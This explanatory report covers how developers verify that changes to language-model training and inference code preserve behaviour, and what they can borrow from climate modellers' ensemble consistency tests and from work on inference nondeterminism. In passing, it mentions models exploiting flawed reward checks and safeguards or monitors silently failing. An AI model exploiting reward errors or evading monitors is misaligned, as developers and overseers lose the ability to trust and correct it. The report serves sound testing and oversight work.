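# Verifying that changes to AI training and inference code preserve behaviour

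## What can change when training or inference code changes

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in current models) adjusted during training. Training code produces or adjusts the weights. It also prepares data, calculates rewards and saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Inference code runs the trained model to produce outputs. Developers frequently change both kinds of code to cut costs, gain speed or support a new chip, and they intend most of these changes to preserve the model's behaviour. Verifying that a change does so is a form of software testing, with the unusual difficulty that nobody can say beforehand what most of the outputs should be.

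A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. In 2024 some users complained that the Claude 3 models of the AI company Anthropic had declined since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the developer Simon Willison reproduced, that the models could not have drifted because tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen file and ran exactly the same software. His argument also depends on the software staying correct. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a later wave of complaints with causes outside the weights. In its worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted token generation, and a latent compiler bug affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

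### One request through inference code

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine. The engine first converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbered words or word fragments. For a chat model, the software also wraps the text in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The request then waits until a scheduler places it in a batch, a group of requests that the hardware processes together. vLLM forms a new batch at each step, so the other requests processed with it change as requests arrive and finish.

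The chip then runs the forward pass, combining the tokens with the weights layer by layer. Small programs called kernels carry out the individual operations, such as matrix multiplication. vLLM lays all the sequences in a batch end to end and uses position numbers and masks to keep the text of one request from affecting the results of another. It also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, so later passes only need to process the newest token.

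The forward pass ends in logits, one score for every token that could come next. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. With logits z and a temperature setting T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token and a high one spreads the choice more widely. The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the process until it reaches a length limit, a stop string or a token that marks the end of the reply. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a tiny change in the logits can tip one close choice and send the rest of the answer elsewhere.

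### One step through training code

Suppose a developer is training a model on example conversations. The data code converts each conversation into tokens and applies a loss mask, which marks the tokens the model should learn to produce, normally its own replies. The forward pass assigns a probability p to each marked token. The loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, so it falls as the model gives them higher probability. The training code then computes the gradient g, which measures how the loss changes as each weight increases, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The simplest update is w ← w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers add further terms to this update.

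The loss that developers watch during a training run can fall even when the code has a bug. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Plumbline* describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code, point out that the loss falls whenever the model fits the tokens it receives, even if they are the wrong tokens. In one framework, the loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash omitted the token that ends a reply, so the model was not trained when to stop. In another case, the loading code transposed some of the weight matrices of gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not catch the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss still fell.

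In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses instead of example replies. Code gives each response a number called the reward, and the update makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a programmatic check, such as comparing a final answer with a reference or running generated code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) warns that programmatic checks can be wrong, and concludes from earlier studies that the outcome depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists simple faults that also matter, including a missing reward that the code silently reads as 0 and padding tokens that are wrongly included in the loss. Because the model generates its responses during training, a change to inference code can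 also affect the weights.

### Changes that should make no difference

The simplest example is a faster kernel, which performs the same operation but arranges the arithmetic differently. Developers often get such kernels from a compiler that rewrites a whole model for speed, such as torch.compile in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write models. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 116 confirmed cases in which torch.compile produced wrong results without crashing or giving a warning. They also show a training run of the OLMo language model that failed to converge because of such a bug.

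Upgrading a library can change code that the developer never opened. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trace several failures in DeepSpeed and Colossal-AI, two frameworks for training across many chips, to late adaptation to new PyTorch versions. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 849 issues from three such frameworks, 37% of which were resolved by managing versions and dependencies. They excluded issues that were fixed inside the framework, so the figure describes users' problems more than faults in the framework code.

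Moving to another type of chip changes the kernels, the compiler and often the number format at once. According to InfoQ, Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says it holds the implementations to strict equivalence standards. The 2025 compiler bug occurred only on Google's chips.

Large models do not fit on a single chip. Engineers can divide the work by copying the model and giving each copy different data, placing successive layers on different chips, or splitting a single layer's matrices between chips (tensor parallelism). The division should not affect the result, but the code must combine partial results exactly once. Wen and colleagues found a framework that summed one gradient twice when it split DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight ways, so some weights received eight times their correct gradient.

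Refactoring can introduce bugs even though it is meant to reorganise code without changing what it computes. Yu and colleagues describe a DeepSpeed change in which developers renamed a class and altered the arguments of its methods but missed some of the places that used them. This caused a runtime error, which made the mistake visible.

### Which behaviour is relevant to safety

Developers already test some behaviour for safety before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers requests that violate the company's usage policy, exploiting flaws in rewards, and a broad assessment of misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that conflict with what the developer intended. When the code changes, the behaviours that matter most are refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, reasoning that a person or a monitoring program can read, and the operation of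 safeguards around the model.

Safeguards differ from the rest because they may not involve the model's weights at all. If a filter times out and the surrounding code lets the request through, the protection is absent even if every logit is correct. A change in how the software separates reasoning from the final answer could leave a monitor with nothing to read. Anthropic (2026) summarises deployment safeguards alongside safety evaluations in its public model reports, and a test of code changes needs to cover both. A case from April 2026 shows why, though it concerned quality and not safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces worse responses to three changes in products built on the model. The programming interface and the inference layer were unaffected, so tests of the model alone would have missed the changes.

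### Three standards of preservation

The strictest standard is bit-for-bit identity, which means that the old and new code produce exactly the same output bits when given the same weights, input and random seed. The comparison needs no statistics or judgement, but it requires the old code to produce the same output on every run. Ordinary code often doesn't, because rounding varies with the order of the arithmetic and the make-up of the batch. A harmless kernel change that adds the same numbers in a different order will usually fail this test.

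Equality within the noise floor allows for this. The noise floor is the difference between runs when nothing that matters has changed, and the standard asks that the distribution of outputs under the new code lie no further from the old one than such variation explains. The same idea works for quantities inside training. For one training step, Wen and colleagues compare the gradient g with a reference gradient by computing

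s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

the size of the difference relative to the size of the reference. They measure one noise floor by repeating an unchanged run and another by lowering the numerical precision of the reference, and fail the code if s exceeds four times the larger floor. In their data, runs of the unchanged recipe with no known defect reached up to 3.44 times the floor, and failed steps with a known defect started at 4.35. The threshold separates the two groups, but with little room to spare.

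The loosest standard is equal judged behaviour. A person, a program or another model sorts each response into categories such as refusal and compliance, and the developer compares the results from before and after the change. The developer can check that the overall rate stays within an equivalence margin chosen before the test, or count flips, which are prompts whose judged outcome differs.

If the logits are identical at every step, and the sampler, seed and grader have not changed, the other two standards follow for that input. Identical text is weaker evidence, because slightly different logits can produce the same text on one draw and different text on the next. Equality within the noise floor limits changes in judged behaviour only loosely. The total variation distance between old and new is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. If it is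 at most δ for each token, whatever came before, the chance of a refusal can differ by up to nδ over a response of n tokens. With δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, that allows a difference of ten percentage points. Real shifts may be far smaller, but a token-level test with that tolerance cannot rule out one this large. Average rates can also obscure important changes. If 20 prompts out of 10,000, possibly the dangerous ones, go from refusal to compliance, the overall refusal rate changes by only 0.2 percentage points.

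Equal judged behaviour doesn't imply much about the stricter standards either. A reworded refusal still counts as a refusal, and the refusal rate stays the same if equal numbers of responses flip in each direction.

A test can show that a change meets a given standard only for the inputs and settings tested. Li and colleagues found that compiler bugs often appear only with unusual parameters or extreme values. Nine of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found depended on sequence length. A thousand matching answers to short prompts on one chip are therefore poor evidence that answers to long prompts will match on another chip.

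### Reference outputs and the missing right answer

Most language model outputs have no simple check like the one for a sorting program, where anyone can see whether the list is in order. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) identifies the lack of one as the main obstacle to detecting faults that do not cause a crash. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal oracle is feasible, because what counts as correct varies with the operation, the input and the context.

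In practice, people notice obvious symptoms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, examined 102 bugs that produced unexpected tokens. The symptom was garbled characters in 37 of them, incoherent text in 20, differences between settings or environments in 17, abnormal length in 15 and repetition in 13. A model that had become slightly more likely to answer harmful requests would show almost none of these symptoms.

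Developers compare the new code's output with a reference output, a stored or independently computed result that some projects call a golden value or a baseline. The old code's output is the easiest reference to obtain. Matching it shows that the change preserved behaviour, but not that the code is correct, because any fault in the old code also affects the reference.

An independent implementation can expose such inherited faults. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the slower Hugging Face Transformers library as the reference for optimised inference engines. In one example, a sum about a sandwich order, the reference gives the correct total of $29, while vLLM gives $100 in fluent sentences. The cause was a mistake in how the Gemma 3 model attended to earlier tokens. It cut the model's score on a common benchmark by nearly 30% but raised no error, and developers spent months misdiagnosing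 it. To tell such faults from rounding, *Ekka* runs the reference at both low and full precision. It measures how far the optimised engine's result and the low-precision reference's result each are from the full-precision result, then divides the first distance by the second. A ratio near 1 suggests that rounding alone explains the difference, and a persistent jump in the ratio points to the component at fault.

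How much a comparison with a reference proves depends on how independent the reference is. Wen and colleagues cite a test in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs, plausibly because both routes shared the faulty logic. They never take their own references from the code under test. This left them without a reference for the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no Hugging Face implementation at the versions they tested, so their check of a training step could not assess those layers.

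### How common silent errors are

A silent error is a fault that produces wrong results without a crash or an error message. In the largest general study, Chen and colleagues classified 1,000 fixed bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch and two other frameworks. They found that 51.4% caused crashes and 24.3% caused wrong behaviour without a crash. Of the 243 bugs in the second group, 115 corrupted intermediate values, 105 corrupted the model's predictions and 23 produced the wrong model structure. In later studies of narrower fields, the share of silent errors ranged from 13% to 52%.

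| Study | What the researchers examined | Wrong results without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 bugs in four AI frameworks | 24.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in five inference engines | 13% overall; 18% of those during serving |
| Li and colleagues | 296 high-priority PyTorch issues | 19.2%, counting compiler bugs only |
| Wen and colleagues | 61 problems in training five new models | 52% |

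The percentages are not strictly comparable because the definitions differ and, more importantly, because the researchers found the bugs in different ways. The studies of frameworks and engines start from bugs that somebody noticed and reported. They probably understate the silent share, since a crash is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong number. Wen and colleagues searched for problems by checking each part of training against a reference, and 32 of the problems they found (52%) were silent. At least 16 of those 32 were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. However, new models on freshly adapted code are likely to be worse than average, so the 52% figure does not apply to mature systems.

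Silent errors also arise in several parts of the code. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved cases from vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang. They attribute 30.6% to the engine's own logic, 25.5% to the implementation of particular models, 24.5% to kernels and 19.4% to numerical precision alone, with no logical mistake. In that last group, a fault is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. The symptoms in all these studies are problems such as lower benchmark scores, garbled text and wrong intermediate values. None of the researchers counted changed refusals or safeguards that failed to run, so it is unknown how often silent errors affect safety-relevant behaviour.

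## How climate modellers decide whether a code change is acceptable

A climate model divides the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice into grid cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change from one time step to the next. The simulated weather is chaotic, so a difference in the last digit of one temperature soon leads to different storms on different days, but the long-run averages that make up the climate should stay the same. When modellers change a compiler or move to a new supercomputer, they therefore expect different numbers, and they have long had to decide whether the simulated climate is still the same.

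Two American projects, the Department of Energy's Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM) and the Community Earth System Model (CESM), have documented their procedures in detail. CESM comes mainly from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado.

### Three classes of change

The E3SM project uses two sets of tests to classify code changes by their effect on the output. The examples below come from *Towards Ensuring Statistical Climate Reproducibility of Earth System Models*, by Mahajan, Kelleher and colleagues.

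| Effect of the change | Examples | Bit-for-bit tests | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | A new output variable; a new feature that is switched off | Pass | Pass |
| Different bits, same climate | Moving to another machine; refactoring; a new GPU kernel | Fail | Pass |
| Different climate | New physics modules; new parameter settings | Fail | Fail |

In E3SM's review policy, a "roundoff" change is one that alters the bits of the output but not the simulated climate. The new code would match the old code in exact arithmetic. With finite precision, their results diverge exponentially fast, but their climates converge as the averaging time grows.

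Only a change that alters the simulated climate triggers an extensive scientific review, in which the developers must demonstrate an improvement. One version of the policy, also from E3SM, requires reviewers to approve an overview document before the developer submits any code. The developer must also run a long simulation and compare it with the official reference simulation. The policy has separate rules for what E3SM calls "stealth features", which developers often add to the code switched off. A feature that is off can pass every bit-for-bit test even if nobody has tested it switched on, so the policy also calls for simulations of stealth features, including a ten-year "sanity check".

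This system depends on telling changes that only affect roundoff from those that alter the simulated climate. E3SM's *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit* reports that before the project had a reliable way to do this, reviewers had to treat every change that altered the output bits as if it altered the climate. Reordering some additions for speed required the same slow review as rewriting the cloud physics, and the outcome often depended on subjective expert opinion.

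### The older practice: comparing 400-year simulations

CESM had the same problem. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, describe how modellers used to check the model after moving it to a new machine. The modellers ran a simulation of several hundred years, typically 400, on the new machine and compared it with the same simulation from a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then looked at all the results and decided whether to approve them.

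The simulation was long because a small software fault may take years to affect the simulated climate. But the procedure took a lot of computing time, and its outcome depended on who judged the results. Baker and colleagues add that the lack of a clear measure limited developers' ability to introduce faster code. A more basic difficulty, which Baker (2024) raises in *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development*, is that "climate-changing" has no clear definition.

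In 1997, Rosinski and Williamson proposed an earlier shortcut, which was to change the starting temperature by a tiny amount, measure how fast the difference grew over several simulated days, and accept a new machine if its results diverged from the old machine's no faster than that. This stopped working because later versions of the atmosphere code amplified small differences so strongly that they exceeded the tolerances within the first few time steps.

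Baker and colleagues ask whether the new runs can be statistically distinguished from a collection of accepted runs. A computer can answer this question, which replaces the question of whether the new output is correct.

### The CESM ensemble consistency test, step by step

The test begins with an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ only in some harmless way. CESM's software engineers run 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine with an accepted version of the code. Each run starts with a different random change to the atmospheric temperature, on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. The weather in the runs soon diverges, but their statistics should stay the same. One year is too short to establish a climate, but it is long enough to show how much equally valid runs differ, which is the test's noise floor.

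The software then reduces each run to 120 numbers. It takes 120 atmospheric variables, such as cloud cover and surface fluxes, and averages each one over the year and over the whole globe. Because the variables have very different units and sizes, the software standardises them. For a variable with value x in a given run, it computes

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that variable across the 151 runs.

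Many of the 120 variables rise and fall together, so simply counting how many fall outside their usual range could count one disturbance many times. The test therefore uses principal component analysis, which converts the variables into 120 uncorrelated weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between runs as any single weighted sum can, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. This also makes the test sensitive to relationships between variables. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rainfall and a cloudless sky, which might each be ordinary alone but are very unusual together.

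In Baker and colleagues' ensemble, the first two components account for about 21% and 17% of the variation. Analysts in other fields often keep only a few leading components. This test keeps 50, because a bug may show up in a combination of variables that normally varies very little.

To check a change, a developer uses the new code to run three one-year simulations, each with a different starting perturbation. The software standardises the results with the stored values of μ and σ and converts them into component scores. A component fails in a run if its score lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. The change fails if at least three components each fail in at least two runs.

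Price-Broncucia and colleagues derive how often this rule should reject harmless code. If the scores follow a normal distribution with known spread, one component fails in one run with probability r = 0.0455. It fails in at least two of three runs with probability

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006.

With N independent components, the chance that three or more of them fail is

1 − Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2.

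For N = 50 this comes to about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues estimated the rate by simulation and chose the settings to give 0.5%. They kept it low in case the ensemble did not contain all the variation they would want to accept.

### Which changes passed and which failed

Baker and colleagues checked the test by applying it to changes whose effects they thought they knew, then to some they were unsure about.

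| Change | Expected climate | Components that failed in two or more runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other compilers or compiler versions; no optimisation; no threading | Same | 0 to 2 | All 5 passed |
| Ten changed parameters, such as dust emissions and cloud humidity | Different | 9 to 45 | All 10 failed |
| One changed parameter for horizontal diffusion | Different | 1 | Passed |
| Nine other machine configurations | Same | 0 to 5 | 6 passed, 3 failed |
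| Three compiler versions with aggressive optimisation | Unknown | 1, 1 and 38 | 2 passed, 1 failed |

The diffusion parameter is the clearest miss. It mainly affects small-scale features and extremes, such as intense precipitation, and an annual global average smooths these out. The failures on other machines were close to the threshold. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the machines with new runs, some runs passed and others failed, so a single result on those machines was weak evidence. They later traced the failures on one of them, Mira, to the fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third with one rounding step instead of two. Mira passed when they disabled the instruction.

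The test also caught accidental errors. An early version failed decisively on Mira but passed on every other machine, and the investigation led to an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in a particular order. In another case, developers replaced the sea-ice code with a version that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged. Between 19 and 20 components failed with each of three compilers, compared with no more than one before the replacement. Separate tests of the ice code had missed the errors because they did not cover the mode the full model used.

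### A test that needs only nine time steps

The one-year test needed far less computer time than a 400-year simulation, and *Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) shortened it much further. The new test takes the global averages at the ninth time step, after four and a half simulated hours. By then the tiny starting perturbation has spread to nearly all the variables but has not yet swamped them. A run takes about one-seventieth of the computer time of a simulated year. The researchers used 108 variables and an ensemble of 350 runs, the smallest size that kept the false-alarm rate low and stable.

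Because the runs took little computing time, Milroy and colleagues could also report a failure rate for each change instead of a single pass or fail. They ran each changed version 30 times and applied the rule to all 4,060 possible sets of three runs. The harmless changes failed in close to 0% of sets, while the ten parameter changes that had failed the one-year test failed in 100%.

The two tests disagreed in a few cases. Milroy and colleagues made bare glacier ice absorb all sunlight, which affected only 0.36% of grid cells. This change failed the nine-step test in 96.3% of sets but the one-year test in only 12.8%, because feedbacks had blurred the effect by the end of the year. The nine-step test also detected the diffusion change that the one-year test had originally missed. But swapping one acceptable random-number generator for another failed the nine-step test, even though it had no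 detectable effect on the annual averages.

The researchers had to construct examples of changes that the short test missed and the one-year test detected, because none of the changes that scientists and engineers suggested behaved that way. In one example, they set surface reflectivity to zero north of 57 degrees. The simulation starts on 1 January, when that region receives almost no sunlight, so the change has little effect in the first few hours.

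Milroy and colleagues recommend running the nine-step test first and accepting the change if it passes. If it fails, the developer runs the one-year test, and a second failure confirms the difference. If the change passes the one-year test, the developer has to work out whether the short test detected a difference that doesn't matter for the climate or one that takes more than a year to develop. This still requires expert judgement, but for far fewer changes than before.

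### E3SM's own tests

According to *Improvements in Reproducibility Testing Through False Discovery Rate Correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2023), the E3SM project runs hundreds of tests every night, most of which check for bit-for-bit identity. A few statistical tests cover changes that alter the bits. One checks for abnormal growth of small differences within a single time step, and can identify which piece of physics code starts it. Another simulates ten minutes to check whether the error from using finite time steps shrinks as it should.

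The main climate test compares 30 runs of the old code with 30 runs of the new code. *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) describes this test and proposes an improvement. Each run simulates 14 months, and the test discards the first two. It then compares each of 120 variables using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. At the usual 5% significance level, about six variables would appear to differ by chance. The original test therefore failed a change only if more than 13 variables differed, a threshold researchers had found by repeatedly drawing pairs of groups from a large ensemble of unchanged runs.

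Such a threshold can go out of date when the model changes. Kelleher and Mahajan's large ensembles for checking it took about 3,700 node-hours, where one node-hour is an hour on one computer of a cluster. Their improved version uses a standard correction for multiple tests. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for any position i at which

p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / m.

If there is one, the change fails. With 120 variables, a single variable can cause a failure on its own only if its p-value is about 0.0004 or less. This rule doesn't need a threshold derived from a large ensemble, and it detects a few very strong differences that the older count would miss.

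In resampling experiments, the correction reduced the average false-positive rate from 4.6% to 3.2%. In 53 nightly tests during a period when the output stayed bit-for-bit identical, it reduced false alarms from four to one (7.5% to 1.9%). The resampling is better evidence because the nightly figures rest on so few alarms.

Kelleher and Mahajan also measured the test's sensitivity by altering a turbulence parameter by known amounts. The test detected a 5% alteration more than 90% of the time with the correction and more than 80% of the time without it. It flagged a 1% alteration only 3% to 4% of the time, which is no better than chance. A developer whose change passes can infer that its effect is probably smaller than that of a 5% alteration to this parameter. Without such a comparison, a pass could mean only that there were too few runs to detect a difference.

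The test has also caught two changes that developers expected to be harmless. One altered chemical reactions in cloud water and affected the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. The other reorganised the ozone settings and raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. The developers reverted both changes and reworked them until the simulated climate stayed the same.

### Extending the test to other models

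For years the CESM test was specific to CESM, partly because its settings had come from trial and error. Price-Broncucia and colleagues devised a procedure for choosing them. Developers first run a large trial ensemble and find the time step by which the perturbation has spread through the outputs. They keep enough components to explain 95% of the variation, then adjust the ensemble size and the permitted number of standard deviations until false alarms fall to about 0.5%.

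For MPAS-A, a separate atmosphere model, the procedure gave 12 time steps, 26 components and 200 runs. CESM also needed new settings, with 130 components and 1,800 runs, because its default output had grown from 108 usable variables to 275. With that many components, the original limit of two standard deviations would reject more than 4% of harmless changes, so the researchers widened it to 2.24.

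They tried the test on a typical refactoring mistake by rewriting a small piece of MPAS-A that applies a minimum amount of smoothing in the top layers of the atmosphere, once correctly and once with a counter off by one. Neither version matched the original bit for bit. The usual measure, root-mean-square difference from the original, hardly distinguished them. For horizontal wind after six simulated hours, it was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one. The ensemble test failed the correct version in 0.22% of sets and the faulty one in 100%.

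Moving MPAS-A to a new machine produced a failure rate of 88%, again because of fused multiply-add, an instruction that in theory makes the arithmetic more accurate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues emphasise that a failure like this shows only that two versions differ, not which one is right. They also could not settle how to test a switch from double to single precision, because the starting perturbations are so small that single precision rounds them away. AI developers often reduce precision to save money, so they also need a perturbation that the lower precision does not round away.

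### What happens after a failure, and who may accept a new baseline

CESM's engineers run the consistency test on every supported machine before they create a new beta version whose output is no longer bit-for-bit identical. A failure on any machine delays the version and starts an investigation. Finding the cause can take a long time, so when the newest compiler failed with aggressive optimisation, Baker and colleagues decided it was more productive to stop using that combination than to search 1.5 million lines of code.

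Sometimes a code change fails the test because it was meant to improve the simulated climate, which makes the old ensemble the wrong reference. CESM's engineers generate a new ensemble when a version contains a scientific change known to alter the climate, which happens several times a year on average. In E3SM, scientists with expertise in the new code must approve the change before the project generates a new baseline ensemble.

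E3SM does not replace its baseline ensemble after each roundoff change, so the nightly test compares the current code with the climate that scientists last approved. Any small climate shifts from a series of supposedly harmless changes would therefore add up until the test could detect them. Replacing the baseline after every change would hide this drift.

The stored results for bit-for-bit tests need more frequent updates, and E3SM gives this job to integrators, the people who merge other developers' code. Under draft guidelines from E3SM (2015), the developer records that a change alters results only by roundoff, and the integrator confirms with the developer that the necessary tests were run. E3SM's *Integrator Guide* allows only one merge a day that alters the bits, so that it is clear which change caused a difference. According to E3SM's *Integrator Mailing List*, if all the differences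 are expected, the integrator merges the change and asks for the new results to be "blessed" on the same day. Otherwise, tests of the main version of the code would fail because the stored results would be out of date.

### Known good output at the Met Office

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has a similar process for its forecasting software. Its developers compare test results with stored files called known good output. According to the Met Office's *Known Good Output (KGO)* page, results are normally expected to stay the same when new code is present but switched off, with exceptions that include bug fixes and new or improved science. UKCA's *Using the UM Git test suites*, which covers the Met Office's long-standing weather and climate model, the Unified Model, notes that developers who intend to change the results should expect the comparison to fail.

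Who can replace the stored output varies between models. For LFRic, a newer system, developers include updated checksums (short codes computed from the output) with their code, so reviewers see both together. For the Unified Model and the land-surface model JULES, the reference files are in a separate area that only one central team can access, so a developer cannot make a failing test pass by quietly replacing them.

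Human approval is also divided among people with different responsibilities. The Met Office's *Approval Process* assigns an owner to every file, and the owners must check each changed file, however small the change. If a change alters known good output, Met Office review slides (2017) also require the reviewer to check that the developer has documented its effect on forecast performance and that the owners of every affected model configuration have approved the change. The owners therefore judge the change by its effect on forecasts as well as by its code.

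Faults can still get through. According to the Met Office's *Final Steps* page, when the overnight tests fail and nobody can fix the problem at once, the main version closes to new changes. The team then makes a simple correction if one is obvious, and otherwise removes the change that caused the failure.

### What carries over to AI

Like climate modellers, AI developers can classify changes by their effect on the output, measure ordinary variation before judging a difference, and restrict who may replace a reference. They can also check their tests, as the climate researchers did, by introducing faults of known size and recording how many the tests catch. This matters because these climate tests accept a change when they find no significant difference, so a weak test may accept a change it should reject. Testing against an equivalence margin avoids this problem by requiring evidence that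 any difference is smaller than the margin.

The most obvious obstacle to testing AI code with ensembles is the amount of computing they require. Thirty low-resolution E3SM runs take about 53 node-hours, which is little enough for a project to run them every night. No developer could train a leading language model 151 times to learn how much the result varies, although repeating short stretches of training is more practical. Ensembles are easier to use for inference, since a developer can run the same trained model many thousands of times.

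Climate models also differ from inference code in that their parts influence one another. Dark glaciers in 0.36% of grid cells altered global averages within hours, which is why a short test of averages catches so much. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found it very difficult to devise a realistic change to the atmosphere model that did not affect those averages. Inference code keeps requests separate by design, so a fault that affects only long prompts may not show up in the answers to short ones, however often a developer repeats them.

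Climate modellers also have an agreed list of physical quantities to average. Kelleher and Mahajan suggest applying their method to AI models that predict weather and climate, which produce the same kinds of quantities, but they have not yet tried it. No comparable list exists for a chat model's answers, and the answers that matter most for safety may be very rare. Rare events are hard to test even in climate models. Kelleher and Mahajan cite earlier work in which ensembles of about 60 runs often showed no significant difference in extreme temperature and rainfall, even when the averages clearly differed. An average refusal rate can also hide a few dangerous requests that the model has started answering, so AI developers need prompts chosen to find them.

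## Why unchanged code gives different outputs, and how to make it repeat itself

A language model may give two different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at temperature 0, where the engine always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random. If the old code's outputs vary from run to run, comparing them with the new code's outputs cannot show which differences came from the change. The variation starts with rounding, and developers can now remove most of it, though doing so slows the code down.

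### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. When a computer adds a very small number to a very large one, rounding can wipe out the small one. An example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

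0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first sum, 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the bracketed sum. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The order of addition therefore affects the result. The article also gives an example in which eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero produce 102 different totals when added in shuffled orders.

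A logit is the result of a long series of such sums. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number after 5.0 is 5.03125. Suppose tokens A and B have nearly equal logits, and a harmless reordering of the sums shifts each logit by less than 0.001 before the final rounding. The boundary between rounding down to 5.0 and rounding up to 5.03125 is 5.015625.

| Order of addition | A before and after rounding | B before and after rounding | Top token |
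|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0160 → 5.03125 | 5.0150 → 5.0 | A |
| Second | 5.0155 → 5.0 | 5.0157 → 5.03125 | B |

At temperature 0, the engine now picks B instead of A. Random sampling is less sensitive to the swap. If A and B were the only candidates at temperature 1, the probability of A would fall from 50.8% to 49.2%, so an engine using the same random number before and after the swap would change its choice about 1.6% of the time.

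In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how one changed token affects the rest of an answer. They generated answers to 350 requests one at a time, then repeated the requests on a busy server. The two versions of an answer commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged again almost immediately.

### The batch as the main cause

Thinking Machines Lab showed that atomic additions, which are often blamed for the changing order, are not the main cause in inference, because the forward pass of a typical language model contains none. Some GPU kernels use them to add each core's partial result to a total as soon as that core finishes, so the order depends on tiny differences in timing. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU with the same data, gives the same bits every time.

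The main cause is that batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. To keep all the cores busy, a fast kernel divides its work differently for four requests than for 400, which changes the order of addition. The server would give the same answers if the same requests arrived in the same batches, but no user controls what everyone else sends.

To test this explanation, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

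*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account. Its experiments gave bitwise identical results when the hardware, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips all stayed the same, except with one type of kernel for compressed weights. Changing only the batch size changed the results.

Most of the variation is harmless rewording, at least in mathematics. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models the 1,319 grade-school problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text of 790 answers from one model and 484 from the other, but it changed the final answer to only 33 and 16 problems, respectively. Batching can also change whether a model refuses a request, which matters more for safety.

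### Kernels that ignore the batch

*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request sits in it. This is a stronger requirement than repeatable results at one batch size. Only three kinds of operation in a standard model add up many numbers within a chip, so Thinking Machines Lab needed invariant versions of those three.

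**Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, so some cores are idle when the batch is small. An ordinary kernel would use those cores by splitting the sums, which would change the order of addition.

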